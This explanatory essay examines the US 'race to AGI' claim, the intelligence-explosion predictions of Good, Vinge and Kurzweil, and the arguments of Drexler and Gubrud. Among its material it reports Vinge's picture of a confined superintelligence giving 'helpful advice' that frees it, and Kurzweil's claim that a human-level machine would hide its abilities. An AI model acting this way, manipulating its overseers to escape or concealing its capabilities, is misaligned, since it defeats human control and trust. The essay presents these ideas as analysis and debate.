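# The American "race to AGI": its origins in predictions of an intelligence explosion, and the arguments for and against it

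## What the "race to AGI" claim says

The "race to AGI" is the idea that the United States is competing with other countries, above all China, to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that does most mental work at least as well as capable people. People who hold this view usually add that the United States must win. Politicians of both major American parties and the heads of several AI companies describe AI development this way, though they do not all mean the same race.

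The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission states the claim most plainly. The Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of economic relations with China, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The comparison to the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War implies that AGI is one definite thing, which a country either has or lacks, and that coming second would be a disaster.

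The recommendation is a conclusion. The premises behind it are worth writing out one by one, because they are open to quite different objections.

### The terms

A model is a trained AI program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, that companies use to train and run models. The need for compute helps explain why most accounts of the race include only two competitors. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that only rich states that control AI labs, data centers and chip factories could develop the most powerful systems first. That leaves the United States with its allies, and possibly China.

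AGI has no agreed definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that can automate most of the tasks people do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires the system to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The Commission described even more capable systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Many writers would call that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

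The case for racing is much stronger for superintelligence than for AGI. Katzke and Futerman base their analysis on superintelligence because it offers the clearest route to a decisive military advantage. With AGI, a country might gain mainly by spreading the technology through its economy, whether or not it led in developing it. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers, using the loosest definitions, maintain that AGI has already arrived. If they are right, AGI has not brought anyone dominance, and gaining it would require more advanced AI.

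### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the case for racing runs as follows.

1. AI that can do AI research will improve itself very fast.
2. Whoever gets there first gains lasting dominance.
3. China is trying to get there first.
4. A Chinese win would be worse than the dangers of hurrying.
5. So the United States should race.

Step 1 is the idea of an "intelligence explosion". According to Amadori and colleagues, its supporters expect that once AI systems do most AI research, the supply of human experts will no longer limit the pace of research. AI might even ease shortages of compute by designing better chips. Each round of progress would speed up the next, so a gap between the leader and the followers would widen by itself.

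That widening gap makes step 2 plausible. With ordinary progress, a country six months ahead has about six months' worth of advantage, but if progress compounds, six months could separate a system at roughly human level from one far beyond it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take this passage to capture the essence of the view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage".

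Supporters of racing sometimes treat step 3 as a working assumption. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI project, told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. That assumption may be prudent for planning, but it is a weak premise because no evidence about what China is doing could count against it.

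On step 4, the interviewer asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He granted that there were risks along the way, but answered first with a preference: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." The reply compares two possible owners of the technology. The question was about a technology with no effective owner. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made the comparison that step 4 requires, though about military AI in general, when he asserted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote the remark. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI to act as its makers and users intend.)

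Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, add to this list the premise that AGI is feasible soon, since few people would hurry toward something far in the future. They define "racing" as letting the goal of building AGI first drive most decisions. In practice, this means avoiding rules that slow one's own developers and trying to slow the other side's.

There is also the question of how the rivals' choices interact. To show how the case for racing works, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it as a game between two countries:

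- If neither races, each gets 3.
- If both race, each gets 2.
- If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Only the order of the numbers matters. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Yet both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, the argument doesn't need step 3, because the United States should race even if China has no plans to.

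Katzke and Futerman dispute the payoffs. They argue that a technology strong enough to overwhelm a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. Each country would therefore prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma. If they are right, the case for racing depends heavily on what China is doing and on what each side believes about the other.

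### Four things called "the AI race"

Public statements rarely make clear which contest the speaker means. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and presents the line as typical of the mood in Washington. Rendall and colleagues cite a September 2026 statement by President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At least four different contests are called the "race to AGI", and most of them don't depend on the five-step argument.

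In international relations, an **arms race** is a build-up of military power by rivals, each responding to the other. Michael Wallace proposed a test for one in 1979, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies it to AI. Wallace looked for "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations" caused by the rivalry itself. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 percent.

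The battleships that Britain and Germany built against each other before 1914 are a standard case of an arms race. A battleship has no civilian use, and each navy could count the other's, whereas AI has many civilian uses and is hard to count. One estimate put US defense research spending on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget and far too little to qualify as an arms race. That figure is now old, and a newer one might differ. The other half of the objection to calling AI an arms race still seems sound, because private companies do most of the investing and most of what they build is not weaponry. The naval race also had no finish line, since Britain could stay ahead for another year but could not win by launching one particular ship.

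*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* argues that the security dilemma, a broader idea that Robert Jervis set out in 1978, is a better description. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The others may respond, and everyone can end up worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on it, and both sides suffered more without gaining any great military advantage. A security dilemma can arise even with no prospect of a final victory. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can itself create one, because each country reads the other's faster investment as a sign of aggressive intent.

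In an **innovation race**, the contestants try to be first with an invention, and the prize goes wholly or mainly to the winner. When two drug companies pursue the same patent, for example, the winner gets an exclusive right for a set number of years, and the loser's research may be worth very little. The Commission's sentence describes this kind of race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a clearly defined goal state, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. They think a decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal for AI, and they doubt that anything else could be.

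But no patent will protect the first country to build AGI, and only step 2 of the five-step argument gives another reason why followers would be kept out. Recent experience gives step 2 little support. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and said little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked on the same principle. Arbel and Tokson attribute this speed to the release of o1, which showed competitors that the approach worked. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because those depend on industrial capacity and on manufacturing know-how that is hard to copy. And because o1 did not set off an explosion of self-improvement, the episode cannot settle what would happen if step 1 came true.

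*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"; Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) uses "innovation race" more loosely. Its study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU describes a competition in which rivals also cooperate and can both gain, and governments want growth and status as well as security. This is closer to ordinary economic rivalry than to a patent race.

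**Long-run economic rivalry.** Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it has uses across the whole economy, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) puts AI in the same class. The gains from electricity depended on diffusion, or how widely factories, offices and homes used it, and no country "won" it. A country that fell behind in electrification could still catch up, and it was never too late to try.

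The stakes in this kind of contest can still be very large. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives figures for industrialization as a whole. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 percent in Russia. Europe's share of world manufacturing grew from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from roughly a third to 6 percent. Europe's military power grew along with its manufacturing. So someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely can still think AI is important. But the change took a century, and the gains went to several countries that adopted industry broadly, not only to the first.

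**The contest between companies.** Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google in generative AI. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) suggests revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success in such a contest. The company that falls behind loses customers, and the contest need not involve China.

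Companies sometimes invoke the national race to argue for their own interests. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's prospects against China. Step 2 also has a commercial version. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". None of the leading companies had built a lasting lead over the others by May 2026, when Arbel and Tokson described them as trading places on the leaderboards every month.

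Only the innovation race needs the whole argument:

| Contest | Example | Finish line | Steps it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Battleships before 1914 | None | A military form of step 3: the rival is arming |
| Innovation race for AGI | A patent race | Yes, if the winner can shut others out | Steps 1 to 4 |
| Long-run economic rivalry | Electrification | None | A mild form of step 3: China wants to prosper through AI |
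| Contest between companies | OpenAI against Google | None | None |

### Accepting the rivalry without the race

A person can therefore believe that China is a serious rival, and that AI will matter greatly to the outcome, while rejecting steps 1 and 2. Amadori and colleagues call this position the "replacement doctrine" and count it among three main schools of opinion. On this view, AI takes over much of the work people now do but gives no country a weapon that prevails over all others. Someone who holds it can still support limits on chip exports, new power plants and faster adoption of AI by business. But they have no reason to skip safety tests to save three months, because they expect a three-month lead to bring only about three months of advantage.

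Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" largely accept the fast progress described in step 1, but they expect humans to lose control of the resulting AI, which would leave no country to gain the dominance described in step 2.

US policy has drawn on both the rivalry and the race. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House declared a race for "global dominance" and likened it to the space race, which had a finish line. It said the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That is a reason for long-run rivalry even if no one ever builds AGI. Katzke and Futerman drew the same distinction in December 2024. They judged that most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, and argued that the United States could pursue that lead without racing to superintelligence.

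## What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

The case for racing starts from the claim that AI able to do AI research will improve itself very fast. The British statistician I. J. Good argued for this claim in the 1960s. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted when it would happen and called the result "the Singularity", a term the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made famous. The three men predicted different things on different grounds, though people often cite them together as if they had predicted the same event. The differences matter to anyone deciding whether to race.

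### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. In 1951 Turing suggested that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists that passage and dates the first version of Good's own argument to 1959. People now quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965), which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note in the paper reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

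The argument takes up only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
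5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Given the definition, the second and third steps are hard to dispute. The fourth, which Good said would "unquestionably" follow, is much less secure. It requires an estimate of how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to design, and the word "better" specifies neither. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, for example, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement.

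Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. His ultraintelligent machine is what most writers now call a superintelligence, but the third step relies only on its ability to design AI. A machine that surpassed people at designing AI but was poor at everything else could start the same loop. The modern version of the argument therefore refers to AI that does AI research.

Most of Good's paper is about how to build the machine, which he thought would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He proposed a theory of how groups of brain cells work together, and expected the first ultraintelligent machine to "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". That was a good guess, since today's leading AI models are large artificial neural networks. He was less accurate about timing, as he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build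 such a machine within the twentieth century.

According to Gizmodo, discussions of AI and the singularity rarely leave out Good's passage, but people often quote it without its final condition, that the machine be docile. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* stops at "the last invention that man need ever make". Without the condition, the sentence becomes a promise that the machine will take care of everything else.

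Good's paper opens with a less noticed sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He therefore saw a reason to hurry, as people who want to race do today, but his reason was the survival of mankind, and he didn't mention a rival country. He also accepted that the machine would be useful only if people could control it, a worry that many opponents of the race now share.

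### Vinge's limit to prediction

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterward "the human era will be ended." AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for decades, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

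He listed four ways it could happen:

- Someone might build a computer that was awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up".
- People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his thirty-year forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computers until then. He expected superhuman minds to set off Good's loop by creating still more intelligent ones, "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared the change to the arrival of human beings. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would leave people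 roughly where animals are now.

Vinge's own contribution was the idea that people could not predict what would follow the Singularity, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because their job was to imagine specific futures and they kept running into "an opaque wall". Someone in 1993 could work out what faster computers might do, but not what something far more intelligent than any person would decide to do.

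Vinge didn't treat the wall as completely opaque, since he went on to discuss human extinction, immortality and what might become of people who stayed as they were. In the same discussion, he quoted I. J. Good's condition that the machine be docile, and did not believe it could hold. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also thought that locking it up would not help for long. He asked his readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

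Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. Some researchers suspected that single brain cells do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. If so, he expected that computers would become very powerful but never wake up. Hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would not be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

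By 2023, thirty years after Vinge's prediction, nobody had built the kind of superhuman intelligence he meant. His outer limit of 2030 is still ahead.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil reasoned from technology as a whole, and only partly from AI. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to make the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, it also attracts more money and people, which further speeds up its development.

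Kurzweil treated biological evolution and human technology as one continuous process. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a major change took a century or two, and by 2001 it took only a few years.

His most careful evidence concerns computing. He plotted the calculating speed per dollar of 49 well-known twentieth-century machines. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend began long before the microchip and continued as machines moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

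*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, turns the idea into equations. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* the computing power that a given sum buys. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

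Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge grows in proportion to how much there already is, so it grows exponentially, like compound interest at a fixed rate. Kurzweil then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially. This makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. He called this double exponential growth.

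In the appendix, Kurzweil also considered equations of the form d*W*/d*t* = *W*ᵃ, where *a* is greater than 1. Under these, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. He rejected them because, he wrote, infinite knowledge was hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and the data fitted a double exponential. His own equations therefore contain no such singularity. He had already explained in 2001 that growth would stay finite and would only look like a break in history to people living through it.

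### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known number is his prediction that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. This figure follows from his estimate that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years.

Call the rate in 2000 one year of progress per year. If each decade counts at the rate it has reached by its end, the first decade brings 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The whole century then brings

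10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Kurzweil seems to have doubled the rate of progress every decade and applied each doubled rate to the whole decade. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, an account of one of his talks, equates the next 90 years with the last 10,000 and the next 100 with the last 20,000. The method gives a similar figure, 10,220 years, for nine decades. It overstates progress because the rate reaches its doubled value only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total for 100 years is about 14,800.

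The 2090s account for half of the 20,460 years, so the number is correct only if the doubling continues for the entire century. Someone who thinks it will stop in 2050 should expect about 620 years of progress by then. For a claim of this kind, that assumption matters much more than the difference between 15,000 and 20,000.

### The dates: 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it by text cannot tell it from a person. He expects the singularity around 2045.

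Kurzweil's dates come mostly from hardware trends. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion brain cells, each with 1,000 connections that each make 200 calculations per second. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2023, and as much as all human brains together by about 2049. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, traces the 2045 date largely to the same kind of extrapolation, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. The date marks when he expected computing to reach that amount, and he did not calculate when a machine would begin to improve itself.

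In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept both dates in 2024. He recalled that when he first published the 2029 date in 1999, many observers thought machines would never get that far. AI experts surveyed in 2018 still expected it to take until around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus was also 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp". This shift is good evidence that his critics were too confident, but not that his prediction has come true, since forecasters can all be wrong together.

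He also said that by the time a machine could pass his test, and so count as human-level, it would already be far better than the best people in most fields. It would have to hide this to avoid being identified as a machine.

### Three schools

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, published a short essay called *Three Major Singularity Schools*. He complained that people used one word for three separate ideas:

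- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. In its strong form, this school holds that progress follows smooth curves, which let a forecaster say roughly when a particular technology will arrive. Yudkowsky put Kurzweil here.
- **The event horizon.** Once there are minds more intelligent than ours, the future becomes much stranger. In the strong form, nobody can predict it at all. This was Vinge's school.
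- **The intelligence explosion.** Minds that can improve minds close a loop. In the strong form, each improvement brings about more than one further improvement, and intelligence shoots upward. This was Good's school, and Yudkowsky's own.

Yudkowsky noted that the three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong ones. If technology follows curves that let a forecaster predict advances to the year, its future isn't unknowable. And if an intelligence explosion happens, technology will probably stop following those curves.

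None of the three authors fits perfectly into one school. Vinge's date depends on a smooth curve, but his account of what comes next depends on Good's loop. Kurzweil used the loop too. He asked readers to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. He thought one of the first things they would invent was a way to become even more intelligent. He also wrote that a computer which reached human-level intelligence would "necessarily soar past it", because computers are faster, remember more and can copy what they have learned to one another in seconds. In the 2024 book he still expected "self-improving AI" during the 2030s.

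Kurzweil disagreed with Good about who would do the improving. Good pictured a machine separate from its makers, who had to hope it was docile, whereas Kurzweil expected people and machines to merge. In the 2030s, he wrote, people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, and AI will become "an extension of ourselves" instead of a competitor. He predicted that by 2045 this would have expanded human intelligence millions of times. In his account, people themselves become the superintelligence, so the problem of controlling it, which troubled Good and Vinge, mostly disappears.

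Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with AI. A company can train a new AI model in months, while connecting a healthy person's brain to one would require years of medical trials. If machines can improve themselves before people can merge with them, Kurzweil's future looks the same as Good's until they can.

### Objections to the curves

*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's CITP, disputes the 20,000-year figure. A rate of progress that doubles every ten years grows by about 7 percent a year. Extended backward, that growth would mean people made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992, which the post calls impossible by any reasonable definition of progress.

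Kurzweil has a partial answer, because he believes that the acceleration is itself speeding up. Doublings would then have taken much longer in the distant past, leaving more progress there. But the same problem arises within the twentieth century. Kurzweil's essay *Reinventing humanity* put the whole century at about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and his 2001 essay put it at about 25. On either figure, the 1990s, when the rate was close to its 2000 level, must account for something like a third to a half of the century's progress, although the other nine decades produced aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. That share is defensible for information technology but hard to believe for progress in general, and Kurzweil never gave a unit for measuring progress in general.

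Technological progress has no unit, so Kurzweil measured the time between major changes, or "paradigm shifts", which requires someone to decide which changes are major. A writer in 2001 naturally lists the World Wide Web as a separate step and treats "fire" or "the wheel" as a single one, although each of those covers thousands of years of small improvements that nobody recorded. A list made this way will show acceleration toward the present no matter when someone writes it. The computing data are much less open to this objection, since anyone can check a machine's speed and price, but they do not show that medicine or energy is speeding up in the same way.

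Growth in nature usually looks exponential for a while and then flattens, forming an S-curve. Kurzweil's example was rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grew rapidly until they ran short of food and space. He accepted that every technology follows an S-curve, and in 2001 he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits, as had happened at least four times in computing. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't guarantee that another technology will take over, let alone that it will arrive on time.

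The historian Michael Bess also calls exponential growth unsustainable in practice. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make 20 years' worth of progress in 14 years, then the same again in seven, "and so on", and Bess argues in *Appendix L* that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. If each period were half as long as the last, an infinite amount of progress would fit into 28 years and be complete before 2029. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the third batch of 20 years takes about four and a half years and the fourth almost three and a half, so the periods shrink more and more slowly and their total length has no limit. Bess's objection applies to the view that Kurzweil predicted infinite growth, which Kurzweil denied.

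Kurzweil's own later numbers provide a stronger objection to his claim that growth is doubly exponential. In 2001 and again in 2005, he reported that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was getting shorter. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months. He may have measured it somewhat differently, but doubly exponential growth should have brought it well under a year by then. His simpler claim of steady exponential growth did very well. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when his 2005 book came out, so hardware did not level off as Vinge thought it might.

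**The complexity brake.** Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that faster computers would not be enough without the software for human-level thought. He made the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for *Technology Review* written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Writing such software, he argued, would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind, which does not grow exponentially. The further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen called this the "complexity brake". AI Impacts traces his disagreement with Kurzweil to this point, since Kurzweil believed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially too.

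Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had overestimated how much there was to understand, because the design of the brain has to fit into the human genome, which is not very large, and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. He had made the same argument before, in essays that Kurzweil (2020) reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of his book. There he put the genome at about 800 million bytes, which would compress to about 23 million because so much of it is repetition, including one sequence that appears 300,000 times.

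This reply answers only part of the objection, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Kurzweil himself said that the genome produces a brain a million times more complicated than the genome, through a process that includes much randomness and learning from the world.

Progress in AI since then has mostly bypassed this dispute. Developers built the language models of the 2020s by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first having to work out how the brain thinks. That counts against Allen, who expected progress to wait for the science of the mind, and against the route Kurzweil thought most promising in 2001, which was to scan a brain and copy its design. But Allen's idea could still apply to AI research itself. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, that would directly slow the loop of self-improvement Good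 described.

### What the predictions imply for a race

In Kurzweil's equations, *W* stands for the world's knowledge, a shared stock that every country draws on and adds to. He likewise predicted that human-level AI would come from "thousands of little steps", each the next generation of some company's products, rather than from one laboratory.

A country can fall behind on an exponential curve like that, but the curve has no point at which another country wins and shuts it out. Suppose two countries both double their computing power every sixteen months, and one is sixteen months behind. The follower has half the leader's computing power today and will still have half in twenty years. The absolute gap keeps growing, which could matter in a war or a trade dispute, but the follower always reaches the leader's current level sixteen months later.

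Good's loop can produce a winner, because the speed of each country's progress may depend on how good its own machines already are. Take the simplest of the runaway equations that Kurzweil rejected, d*W*/d*t* = *W*², where *W* is a country's knowledge. If the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, the leader's knowledge becomes infinite after half a unit of time, when the follower has just reached 2. Real machines will never become infinitely capable, but growth of this kind would produce the widening gap that step 2 of the case for racing relies on. Whether AI research behaves like this equation or more like Kurzweil's milder ones is an empirical question.

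The example also assumes that the follower cannot copy or steal what the leader learns. If it can, the two countries again share one *W*, and the leader's advantage shrinks to the time that copying takes.

The winner would also have to meet Good's condition that the machine be docile, and Vinge thought that no such machine would be anyone's tool for long. The case for racing also relies on the forecast in step 2 that the winner's dominance would last, which covers the period in which Vinge thought forecasts would stop working.

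## The argument that someone else will build it first

Vinge expected superhuman machines to escape human control, but still thought people would build them, because any country or company that held back would leave the technology to a rival. Some American officials now make much the same argument about China. Writers on future technology made it decades earlier about other rivals.

The argument has four steps:

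1. The technology is possible.
2. Its advantages are so large that anyone who can build it will want to.
3. If one party abstains, another will build it.
4. So abstaining is futile, because it changes who has the technology but not whether the technology exists.

These steps lead only to a prediction. The conclusion "so we must build it first" also requires assuming that the world is better off if "we" have the technology than if a rival does, and that joining the race will not make the danger worse or bring it closer. The early writers mostly accepted something like the prediction but disagreed about what to do.

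### A race for nanotechnology

An early version of the argument concerned nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the subject in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Nobody has built one. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, describes a hypothetical race to develop them. Japan leads, Europe follows and resents Japan's lead, and the United States starts behind but gains speed because of its resources and software skill. Military planners on all sides run war games and keep finding more strategies that a power with superior technology could use. The reasoning is the same as in today's version of the argument, although China isn't one of the leading powers in this scenario.

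The blog post *My Critique Of Drexler* objects that Drexler argued carefully that advanced nanotechnology was possible but gave no good reason to expect it to arrive suddenly. Industry eventually produced jet planes that can circle the world quickly, but that did not mean the first nation with any industry could conquer it. This is a good objection because rivals have time to respond to a technology that arrives in small steps. It is weaker against AI, because Good's loop of self-improvement, if it works, is a reason to expect a sudden jump.

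In May 2025, Drexler argued in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that people should not bet the future on winning an AI arms race. He thinks the course of AI and of its military uses is so uncertain that countries would be more secure if they cooperated.

### Vinge on bans

In 1993 Vinge applied the argument to superhuman intelligence. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

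He argued that competition would undermine safety rules as well as bans. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous design.

Vinge did not explain who the "someone else" would be if every government were afraid. It would have to be a government that cheated, or a private group that no government could stop. Both are possible, but they depend on how hard it is to hide the work, which he did not discuss. The only bans on thinking machines that he mentioned were fictional.

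Vinge's claims about competition and control are also in tension. A company benefits from automating its accounts. But Vinge denied that a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool, so by his reasoning the builder gains little from the last step of building one. People might still take that step, because every earlier one had benefited them and nobody could tell which would be the last. That seems more plausible than the claim that the final prize is irresistible, but it gives a country no reason to want to build such a machine first.

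Vinge did not recommend hurrying. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and thought people still had some freedom to choose the starting conditions. He also wanted more research on ways to strengthen human minds, such as better links between people and computers.

### Gubrud's unstable arms race

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, developed the military side of the argument in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, an early source for the term "artificial general intelligence". He used the term for AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take over "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

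Gubrud considered weapons factories that could copy themselves. He supposed that an assembler might reproduce in about fifteen minutes. Each generation of delay would then put a country at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in weapons, so a country that started one hour late would face a rival with sixteen times as many. The race would slow only when the rivals began to run short of materials and energy, perhaps within hours.

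He argued that AI could lead to the same problem without assemblers, though more slowly. Until now, the need for people has limited the scale of military production, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A fully automated system would have none of these limits, and it could in principle build more of itself.

Gubrud expected self-copying production to make both arms races and crises unstable, in the sense used in Cold War strategy. Each side would have reason to start building early, because surging ahead would bring a significant advantage, and then to strike first, before it lost its lead.

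Yet he doubted that any nation would gain a decisive lead. A lead of a few years would cost a great deal, and followers could soon reach the same point more cheaply. The leader would then have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from rising. Nuclear weapons would still deter attack for much of that time. He also thought that leaders of a democracy would be reluctant to start an unprovoked war against a large power.

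Gubrud still expected a race, because each country would fear that another might get such a lead and would want to prevent that. If he was right, a race is poor evidence that there is a prize to win, since fear of losing would be enough to start one. In 1997 he wrote that "there isn't any race and no one is even close". He expected one to begin once success seemed within about five years' effort. He thought the United States, Japan and Europe would lead, and he listed China among the countries that would join them.

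Gubrud concluded that countries needed to agree on arms control before a confrontation began. He accepted that a ban on using nanotechnology in weapons would be hard to check, but he thought countries could let one another verify that nobody was producing huge quantities of arms or preparing factories to do so. Such checks are harder to apply to AI, because a dangerous program may run in the same data center as a harmless one. Gubrud also warned that a weak agreement would probably collapse in a serious crisis, and he believed that only an integrated international security system would work in the end.

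### Good changes his mind

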